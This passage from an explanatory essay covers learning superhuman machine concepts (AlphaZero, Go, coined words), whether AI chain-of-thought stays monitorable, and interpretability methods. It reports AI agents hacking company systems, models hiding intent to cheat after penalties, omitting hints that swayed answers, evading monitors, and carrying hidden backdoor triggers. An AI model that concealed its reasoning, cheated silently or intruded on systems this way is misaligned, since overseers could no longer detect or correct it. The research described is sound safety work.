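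The study also had no human control group. The computer students had a control that used random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same final test. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might just look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas for a living. The computer students also improved on random positions after studying a concept, so some of what they learned was general, and the same may well be true of the grandmasters.

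### What the filter leaves out

Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that people could learn, so it made sense to discard the rest, but an overseer would worry most about the discarded ones. Many of those candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. Still, we can't tell from the study how many were useful, new and too hard to teach.

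The filter's student was also another version of AlphaZero, with the same kind of network as its teacher. A concept it learned from a few dozen examples might take a person years to learn, and a person who heard an explanation might easily learn a concept that it could not. The method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's space, and it looked for one concept behind each plan. It would probably have missed ideas that make sense only in combination with several other new ones, which are the hardest to learn.

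Kim said in her talk that there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. This is weak evidence of a human limit, because each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, so only one person tried to learn each one, briefly and from four examples. Kim also said that some of what machines know may be impossible for human intelligence to understand, and that people should choose carefully which parts to learn. An overseer has less choice, because the plan determines which concepts she needs.

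### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. Their best-known lesson is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally made that kind of move on the fourth line, because the fifth seemed to give the opponent too much territory. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand.

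Kim thinks people can explain the move in hindsight, given several pages, but still don't know how to generalise it. If she is right, they understand the move but not the concept behind it. But she offered no measurement, and records of later games suggest that Go players learned a good deal from machines in general.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million of professional players' moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded games more often, and their new moves tended to be better than those from before.

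Copying explains some of the improvement, but not all of it. Go teachers used to warn students against invading a corner early in the game, but professionals started doing it soon after AlphaGo's successors did. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 749,190 professional moves with a program's recommendations and found the largest gains early in the game, which is also the easiest part to memorise because every game begins with an empty board. In a 2023 essay, Henrik Karlsson reported that Shin's team had calculated that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60% from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than before.

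A player who finds a good move that the machine would not have played has learned something more general than a list of moves. This may not be a new concept, since players might have become better at weighing familiar ones. And because a program did the grading, players whose style became more like the program's would have scored better even where that style was wrong.

According to Karlsson, the improvement began about eighteen months after Lee's defeat, when players could run a strong program at home. Before that, they mostly had AlphaGo's games to study. Now they could try the move they would have preferred and see how the program countered it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters do the same with AlphaZero. In the published test, the grandmasters could only look at the lines AlphaZero chose.

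### Endgame tables

Chess players have had perfect answers to some positions for decades but have learned rather little from them. Endgame tables now cover all of the roughly 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, and the longest forced checkmate in them takes 549 moves. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and strong chess player, wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves in an earlier record of this kind no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

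People have learned from endgame tables with fewer pieces. In the late 1970s the American champion Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, which experts considered a routine win. His opponent was a computer that defended using a table compiled by Ken Thompson. Browne failed to win within the fifty moves he was allowed, though perfect play would have needed only 31. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on his fiftieth move. He had learned enough to win, but his play was still far from the table's.

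The tables are probably harder to learn from than AlphaZero because they store a separate entry for each position, so the answers for one position need not resemble the answers for another. AlphaZero has to fit everything it has learned about chess into a fixed number of parameters. It can do that only by relying on recurring patterns, which can be taught by example. So the tables are a poor guide to what people could learn from a trained network.

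### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues did not need words because grandmasters are used to learning from positions. In most fields, people would need a way to talk about a machine's concepts, and Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for them. They argue that new words would help even if ordinary language can already describe anything at length. A person without the word "house" could describe one every time, but would find it hard to build on that description to reach "houseboat" or "courthouse". A word also has to capture a useful level of detail, since people would rarely need a term for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table.

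People can have a word for a concept without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what is just beyond their present ability, with help from someone more capable. On this view, a new word is most useful for a concept within that range.

To try out the idea, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent each word. Two of the three words taught the model human concepts, one for answers of a certain length and the other for more varied answers. The third was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. The model scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word to mean whatever distinguished the highest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, the model wrote effusively, and when asked for the opposite, it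 tended to refuse. People could learn from this that the model gave high scores to rich language and low scores to refusals, which is useful to know but can be expressed in plain English.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, and asked a model to explain them. On average, using the word produced 92% of the intended change in the model's answers. The model could often describe what the words did, though it had never seen them defined. The researchers tested each description by using it in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Long descriptions produced 83% of the intended change on average, while the best single-word synonym produced only 39%.

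The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the replies of a second, larger model that had never been trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as meaning "be brief", which an English speaker would not guess. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

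Replacing a word with its description tests whether the description works on the model, but a description that works can still mislead people. The model's description of the word that produced wrong answers mentioned truncated sentences and random characters. A person reading it would expect gibberish, but the examples behind the word were simply incorrect answers. The researchers also chose seven human concepts, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether people could learn a concept that only the machine has.

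New words usually catch on through use, and people and models are not yet good at developing them together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes a game in which partners described pictures to each other over many rounds. Pairs of people developed short, reliable names for the pictures, and so did pairs of AI models, but mixed pairs did much worse. When the researchers told the model to use analogies and keep its messages short, its messages became as brief as a person's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of the same kind. A shared vocabulary seems to depend on the partners finding the same descriptions natural.

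### The model as teacher

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that the model itself should teach people. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person, works out what she does and doesn't know, and chooses its explanations accordingly. A chess tutor of this kind might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, and set puzzles on the boundary between the two. The proposal dates from June 2025, and its examples are hypothetical.

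The proposal tests whether people have learned a concept by having them predict how it applies to new cases, the same test the grandmasters took. When nobody can get the machine's own answer for a new case, the proposal uses results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

Teaching can also do harm. Lun Ai and colleagues (2021) gave people rules that a machine had learned for a simple two-player game. Rules that were short and easy enough to apply helped people play better than those who taught themselves, but rules that were too complex made them play worse. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested classifiers that showed users which concepts lay behind a decision and let them correct those concepts. Making corrections brought people and machine into closer agreement, but did not make their joint decisions significantly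 more accurate and could lead people to trust the machine too much.

A bigger difficulty is that the model may be the only source on the subject. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* accepts that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool if the model is deceptive, and recommends inspecting the model's internals when the stakes are high. It also suggests combining the two methods by questioning a model while altering its internal states, as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes that the researchers made to it.

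An AI that teaches honestly can still teach mistakes. Models often explain their own behavior incorrectly, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the one. They can also be wrong about the subject they are teaching. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. So people can learn a strategy that a machine discovered and apply it in new games. But a student who had learned about rings of stones from KataGo would have learned its mistake, and tests marked by KataGo would not have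 revealed it.

Go players could discover that mistake because a game ends with a winner. In a subject without such a clear result, an overseer could still choose the test cases herself and use what the system does as the answers, rather than what it says it would do. This would expose any mismatch between the system's lessons and its behaviour on those cases, but not on cases she never thought to include, and her idea of which cases matter would have come largely from the lessons.

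## Does an AI's written reasoning stay readable as it improves?

An overseer who has no time to learn a machine's concepts can still read what the machine writes as it works. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into the systems of OpenAI and other firms, including Hugging Face. Outside investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on a later OpenAI model, quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that if the agents had reasoned without text, it "would have greatly undermined our investigation". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

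Models write out their reasoning because of how they are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The numbers for each token pass up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. A high layer's results can reach a low layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in at the bottom of the stack. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

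Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. A calculation of 1,000 steps then needs at least ten passes through the layers, and the model has to write something down between passes, at least nine times in all.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that on hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. The text then contains information the model uses, but that doesn't guarantee people can understand it. They can at present because models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. The paper also distinguishes tasks where a model needs to write down its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to. Overseers can rely much less on a tendency, because further training could remove it.

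Overseers could lose sight of a model's reasoning if its written text turned into a private shorthand, if the text stayed readable but left out the reasoning behind the answer, or if the reasoning moved into the model's internal states. Not all of these changes would involve new concepts.

### Private shorthand

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not encourage the model to reason in clear English. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, the model's reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to read. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, and reported that this made the model slightly less accurate.

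Other models have developed odd vocabularies. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, in which words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" appeared repeatedly where no English writer would use them.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave difficult science questions to 14 reasoning models and had another AI model grade how legible their reasoning was. Most of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote some reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

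Jose tested in two ways whether the illegible parts helped. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%. But when he had models answer the same question many times, the attempts with more illegible text were no more likely to be right. The first result suggests that the illegible parts help, but removing them also leaves the model with a broken text unlike anything it produced in training, which could lower its accuracy even if those parts were useless. The second result fits an explanation Jose calls vestigial tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards everything in a successful attempt, so a model can learn to repeat a meaningless phrase that happened to appear in several successes.

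None of this shows that the models were using new concepts. A mix of Chinese and English is hard for someone who reads only one of them, but a translator can understand it. Most patients can't read a doctor's notes, but the notes mostly abbreviate things the doctor could explain. To show that a shorthand stood for a new concept, researchers would need to find a term that consistently affected the model's answers and that they could not quickly explain in familiar words. Jose's study did not look for such terms.

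### Readable text that leaves out the reasons

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by asking models each question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the models justified the answer on other grounds, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

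In a more extreme case, the text has no content. Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. On the longest lists, it was right about two-thirds of the time when it had to answer immediately, and almost always when it could first write a row of dots. Each dot gave the model another set of internal states to calculate with. This allowed it to do more calculations in parallel, but not to follow a longer chain of dependent steps. The model learned to use the dots only with special training.

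In such experiments, the text usually leaves out reasoning that anyone could understand, such as deferring to a professor or adding up three numbers. When the text is unfaithful, overseers mainly lose facts they could have used, and an honest account would fix the problem.

Taking a hint is also easy, so the model had no need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used tasks that the models could not do without writing out their reasoning, and found that the models then had great difficulty hiding it from a monitor. OpenAI got similar results when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which was new in September 2026. According to OpenAI's report, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, Astra does not seem able to hide reasoning that it needs inside unrelated text.

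According to the commentary, OpenAI takes too much comfort from this. Someone plotting a revolution can make good use of a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, a model can write out the reasoning it needs without revealing what the reasoning is for. Korbak and colleagues had expressed the same reservation about their own argument.

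### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers without writing it as text. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method for this called Coconut. A model normally turns the numbers from its last layer into a single token and reads that token back in. Coconut skips the token and feeds the whole list of numbers, called a vector, back in as the next input. To train the model, the researchers started with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time.

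The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and had mixed results. On school maths problems, the model answered 42.9% correctly with written reasoning, 34.1% with Coconut and 16.5% with no reasoning. On logic puzzles that required finding a route through a web of made-up categories, it answered 97.0% correctly with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. Coconut also needed fewer steps on these puzzles, about 14 on average, compared with about 49 tokens for written reasoning.

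The researchers could partly work out what the vectors were doing. One maths problem asked how far a man ran in a week if he ran three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. When they converted the first vector into its most likely tokens, these included 180 and 9, the two intermediate results a person might use (3 × 60 and 3 × 3). On the puzzles, a vector seemed to represent several possible routes at once, while written reasoning had to follow one. So Coconut's advantage came from representing familiar things in a new format. But the problems were easy and the model was weak, so it had little use for unfamiliar concepts.

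Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) went further with a method called recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same few layers many times before writing each token. Their model had only eight layers, two at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. Repeating the middle ones 32 times gave it an effective depth of

2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

With more repetitions, it could reason for longer between one written token and the next.

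Astra uses some recurrent depth. After the news site The Information reported this, researchers feared that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, replied that the depth of its models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023. At that depth, Astra still has to write down any long reasoning.

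Latent reasoning seems the most likely of these changes to produce concepts that people lack. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the researcher Alex Mallen, who expects that models able to reason privately for any length of time would learn to use concepts "that we fundamentally don't understand". This is plausible because a model that reasons in text has to put its intermediate results into words, which come from human writing. If it could pass on vectors instead, training would reward it for any distinction that led to right answers, whether or not a phrase for it existed. Nobody has yet reported such a concept from a latent-reasoning model, but researchers would have trouble recognising one because they would first have to turn the model's internal states into text.

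### How much a vector can hold

People who worry about latent reasoning often compare how much a token and a vector can carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, writing one token picks out one of 100,000 possibilities, which is at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in sixteen bits, can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or nearly 4,000 times as much.

Both figures are maximums. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely. After "the square root", the next word is almost certainly "of", so it carries hardly any information. The vector reaches its maximum only if the model can produce every possible pattern of bits and respond differently to each. In practice, many patterns differ by amounts too small to affect what the model does.

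Yuri Kuratov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector could hold. They searched for a single vector that would make Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduce a given passage word for word. The longest passage that worked had 1,568 tokens. Assuming three bits per token, that is about 4,700 bits, which is 7% of the vector's theoretical maximum but still far more than one token can carry. However, the researchers found each vector through a long search, and a model might store much less in each vector during ordinary reasoning.

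The comparison also leaves out a second route for information. A transformer keeps its internal states after it writes a token, and it can use them when computing later tokens. Information can return to the first layer only through the written token, but a good deal more can pass directly to later positions at higher layers.

Finally, the bits that store a Coconut vector add, strictly speaking, no information for anyone who has the prompt and the model's parameters, because they could calculate the vector from those. Having the vector only saves them the work. In the same way, the prime factors of a very large number add no information to the number itself, though finding them could take years.

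So the ratio of 4,000 doesn't measure how much better a machine could think without words, let alone how alien its thoughts would be. But the larger capacity matters for concepts that depend on many ideas at once. A model that reasons in text would have to spell out such a concept, or adopt a token as a name for it, before using it in a long chain of steps, while a model that passes on vectors might not have to do either.

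### Better predictors write less

Even without a new architecture, models are getting better at reasoning between one token and the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning text contains when asked. Both abilities make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor. The paper found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning text.

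Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the average surprise is H bits per token, then

perplexity = 2^H.

A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has an H of 3 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. It makes sense that this improves unwritten reasoning, because a model that reaches "347 × 268 =" in its training text has to predict the answer immediately, without writing out any working. It has to predict the last line of a proof or the end of a detective story in the same way.

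The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning helps to explain the timing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reviews perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November. The scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. In the first period, OpenAI's progress came mostly from training models to reason at length, which gave overseers more to read. Since then, more of it has come from pretraining, which lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it calculated the scores on a small amount of text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that perplexity is strongly linked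 to unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, has measured how well models solve maths problems without writing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技. An earlier estimate, from around the time of Astra's release, was 30 minutes. The institute warned then that this figure might be too high, because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data.

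Students can follow the solutions to competition problems, so this result is not evidence that the model used unfamiliar concepts. But overseers do see less of its reasoning about ordinary things. If models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, the unwritten part could also include whole plans that today's models would have to write out.

Models' control over their written reasoning has grown quickly too. In March 2026, OpenAI was pleased to find that models had very little of this control, and that it declined with further training and with longer reasoning. Astra's control, however, increased during reinforcement learning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's tests on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, in which Astra met the testers' requirements about the text 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only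 1.7%.

The institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. They were also better at evading monitors that saw only their actions. The testers had told the models to do these things, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. The institute thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

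OpenAI's researchers blame Astra's decline in monitorability mainly on its greater intelligence, and think recurrent depth had little to do with it. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts this explanation, because the decline was larger than the trend in capabilities would predict. It adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong. OpenAI could reverse a training mistake or a poor architecture choice, but if intelligence is responsible, every better model will be harder to read.

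### Why a machine might go on using language

Language has advantages for a machine as well as for its overseers. Tokens limit the build-up of errors. A vector that passes through a network thousands of times can pick up a little noise each time, while a written "7" remains exactly a 7 however often the model reads it. Training on text is also faster. In pretraining, a transformer can process all the tokens of a document at once because the whole text already exists, but a model that feeds its own vectors back to itself has to calculate them one after another. And a model that works with people, search engines and other AI systems eventually has to put its results into words.

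These are good reasons to expect some kind of written notation to last, but weaker reasons to expect it to be human language. A model could keep exact symbols and still give them meanings that no person knows, much as mathematicians give symbols new meanings when they invent notation. Two copies of the same model could exchange messages in such a notation without any loss. Only the need to deal with people favours human language in particular, and that need applies more to a model's results than to the reasoning behind them.

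Rewarding a model's reasoning for looking good can make that reasoning less honest. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Developers therefore try to keep a model's private reasoning separate from the text they supervise. Pachocki points out that this is getting harder, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, which developers have to supervise.

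Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes training runs at OpenAI in which the AI graders that helped set the rewards could see the chains of thought. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. OpenAI offered evidence that its mistake had not made the AI's reasoning harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Rewarding brevity is another risk, since the easiest words to drop may be the ones that only a human reader needs.

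Developers can also train in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. In the simplest form of this idea, the quantity to increase is

I = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, reasoning),

where H is the reader's uncertainty. If knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict, I is large. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to please one. The researchers tried the method on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression, through training against a monitor, or through training on specially written documents, and monitorability improved in every case. They have not yet shown that the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

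The formula measures information for a reader who can decode it, so a private shorthand could score as well as plain English. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists illegible text as a separate way for monitoring to fail. Developers could add a reward for text that people find clear, much as DeepSeek rewarded R1 for using one language. That should work for shorthand that abbreviates familiar ideas. But when an explanation involves a concept people have not learned, raters could judge only whether it seemed clear, so training would reward seeming clear even when the explanation was wrong.

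## What can interpretability do with a concept nobody can name?

Overseers who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can examine its internal states instead. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a conjecture by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, about how hard this would become as models improved. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own reading of Olah's views.

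The conjecture is that as models become more capable, they get harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to interpret. If a model predicts house prices by adding a fixed amount for each room, anyone can read off the amount. Slightly bigger networks are much harder, and Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As networks become more capable, their concepts get crisper and easier to recognise. His example was InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, which he found easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. He expected this trend to continue up to about human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but "now quite alien".

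Hubinger concluded that interpretability should stay useful up to human-level AI, though perhaps not far beyond it. He also suspected that the final fall in interpretability came from assuming that humans would read the model without help, and that an overseer assisted by AI might keep up. But that overseer would have to trust the assistant, as the English speaker had to trust the Saturnian.

Later evidence doesn't support a steady rise in interpretability. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested nine image networks by showing people pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asking which of two new pictures would activate it more. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some of the latest seemed harder. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of smaller language models,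 and the method worked worse on the bigger ones. But both studies looked at single units. A network can spread a crisp concept over many units, so the concepts themselves may not have become more confused.

There is even less evidence about the final fall. In AlphaZero, the readability of Stockfish's threat score rose and then fell, as Olah predicted, but that was one score in one program. A proper test would apply the same tool to a series of models, including some well beyond human ability in some field, and none of these studies did that.

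### Locating and interpreting

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it, although the two usually happen together. Locating it means finding out where it is in the network, when it is active and what happens if it is altered, while interpreting it means working out what it means. Scientists have often located things before understanding what they were. In 1913, for example, Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of six genes on a fruit-fly chromosome, three decades before anyone had good evidence that genes are made of DNA.

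The definitions start from one particular model:

M = all the distinctions that the model represents and uses

H = the distinctions in M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own

X = M \ H, which is everything in M that is not in H

A member of X is called a "xeno-representation". The counting argument can't show that X has any members, so researchers have to look for them. A candidate must pass three tests. Researchers must be able to find it again across a defined range of inputs. Changing it must change what the model computes or does. Attempts to say what it means must give weak or unstable answers, even though the candidate stays stable.

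The second test needs the most care, because damaging a network almost anywhere changes its behaviour. Researchers should compare the result with the effect of altering a random pattern by the same amount. They should also confirm the effect on data they did not use to find the candidate, since searching thousands of patterns will turn up a few striking effects by luck. The effect need not make sense, as long as researchers define it exactly and measure it the same way each time. For example, it could be a rise in how often the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

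I would not put much weight on the third test alone, since it treats a failure to find a label as evidence.

Labels might be unstable because the pattern mixes two familiar concepts, or because the labelling tool is poor. A candidate can also stop qualifying as X when people learn to explain it. Whatever the retinal networks used to tell men's eyes from women's might have qualified in 2018, but by 2020 researchers could explain a good part of it. So X includes concepts that people have yet to learn as well as those they could never learn.

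No candidate in a language model seems to have passed all three tests yet. Pierucci and colleagues sketch a research programme, and their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. The cat features in image classifiers come closest, but researchers studied them by altering the pictures, not by identifying and altering a pattern inside the network.

### Labels for dictionary entries

People or AI models label a sparse autoencoder's entries by reading the passages that activate them most, and these labels may be wrong. Bills and colleagues scored similar labels for neurons by having a model predict, from the label alone, how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The score is high if the predictions rise and fall with the real activity. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is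 perfect. The team suggested that some neurons might represent concepts people don't understand or have no words for, though the label for a neuron that helps represent several familiar concepts would also score poorly.

In a dictionary, a concept without a human equivalent could appear as an entry that activates reliably on passages with no visible theme. If researchers asked for a label several times, they would get different answers, or one so broad ("formal writing") that it did little to predict when the entry activates. The concept might also have no entry of its own. The dictionary could represent it by combining a few entries with familiar names, and a reader would notice nothing unusual. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which the entries depended a good deal on how researchers trained the dictionary, so it is worth training several before concluding much from one.

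A fluent but wrong label is harder to notice. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares the problem to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, its ears or a rabbit in that position. Similarly, if every wolf in a network's training pictures stood in snow, the network may use snow to identify wolves. Someone who checked its "wolf" unit against those pictures would find a wolf every time and could miss that the unit was responding to snow.

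Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found something similar in the language model BERT. The passages that activated a neuron most strongly suggested one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Such passages may be especially misleading for a concept that people lack, because it could match a familiar concept in its clearest cases and differ from it elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by testing a label on passages that activate the entry only weakly, and on passages that fit the label but don't activate the entry.

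### Descriptions that rebuild the state

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first receives an internal state, h, and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The second sees only the description and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to h, and the score is

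score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average state and the double bars stand for distance. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained the copies on summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

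The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 also did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests that checked whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, but it is weak evidence because the three autoencoders had different amounts of training.

The first copy has to describe every state in words, even one that involves a concept people lack. It might leave the concept out, and the concept would then be part of the reconstruction error, along with many ordinary details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may not be able to name the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. The trigger could be as simple as a date, so a model's failure to describe something doesn't mean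 that people lack the concept.

Training could also produce a private code, in which an odd phrase stands for the concept and only the second copy can decode it. The researchers tested for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the descriptions seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning. But breaking a code for one rare concept would barely lower the average score, so researchers could also look for individual states that the second copy can no longer rebuild after a paraphrase.

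The descriptions are often wrong. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were right, but only 24% of claims about its details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the passage. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, but researchers can edit them and see what happens. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an internal state from each version, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model switched to the intended rhyme about half the time. Editing a fluent but wrong description should not produce the effects its wording suggests.

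A high reconstruction score does not show that a description is true. In a later experiment on a small open model, researchers started one autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After full training, the first scored 0.68 and the second 0.70, but an AI grader judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims to be true, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have carried much of the information. The copy of the model that decodes the descriptions could evidently decode text that would have misled a person.

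### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of tokens instead of sentences. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the internal state would affect the model's likelihood of producing each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later, and average the results over a thousand prompts. This gives them a direction for each token, and a state that points strongly in that direction tends to make the model say that token at some point.

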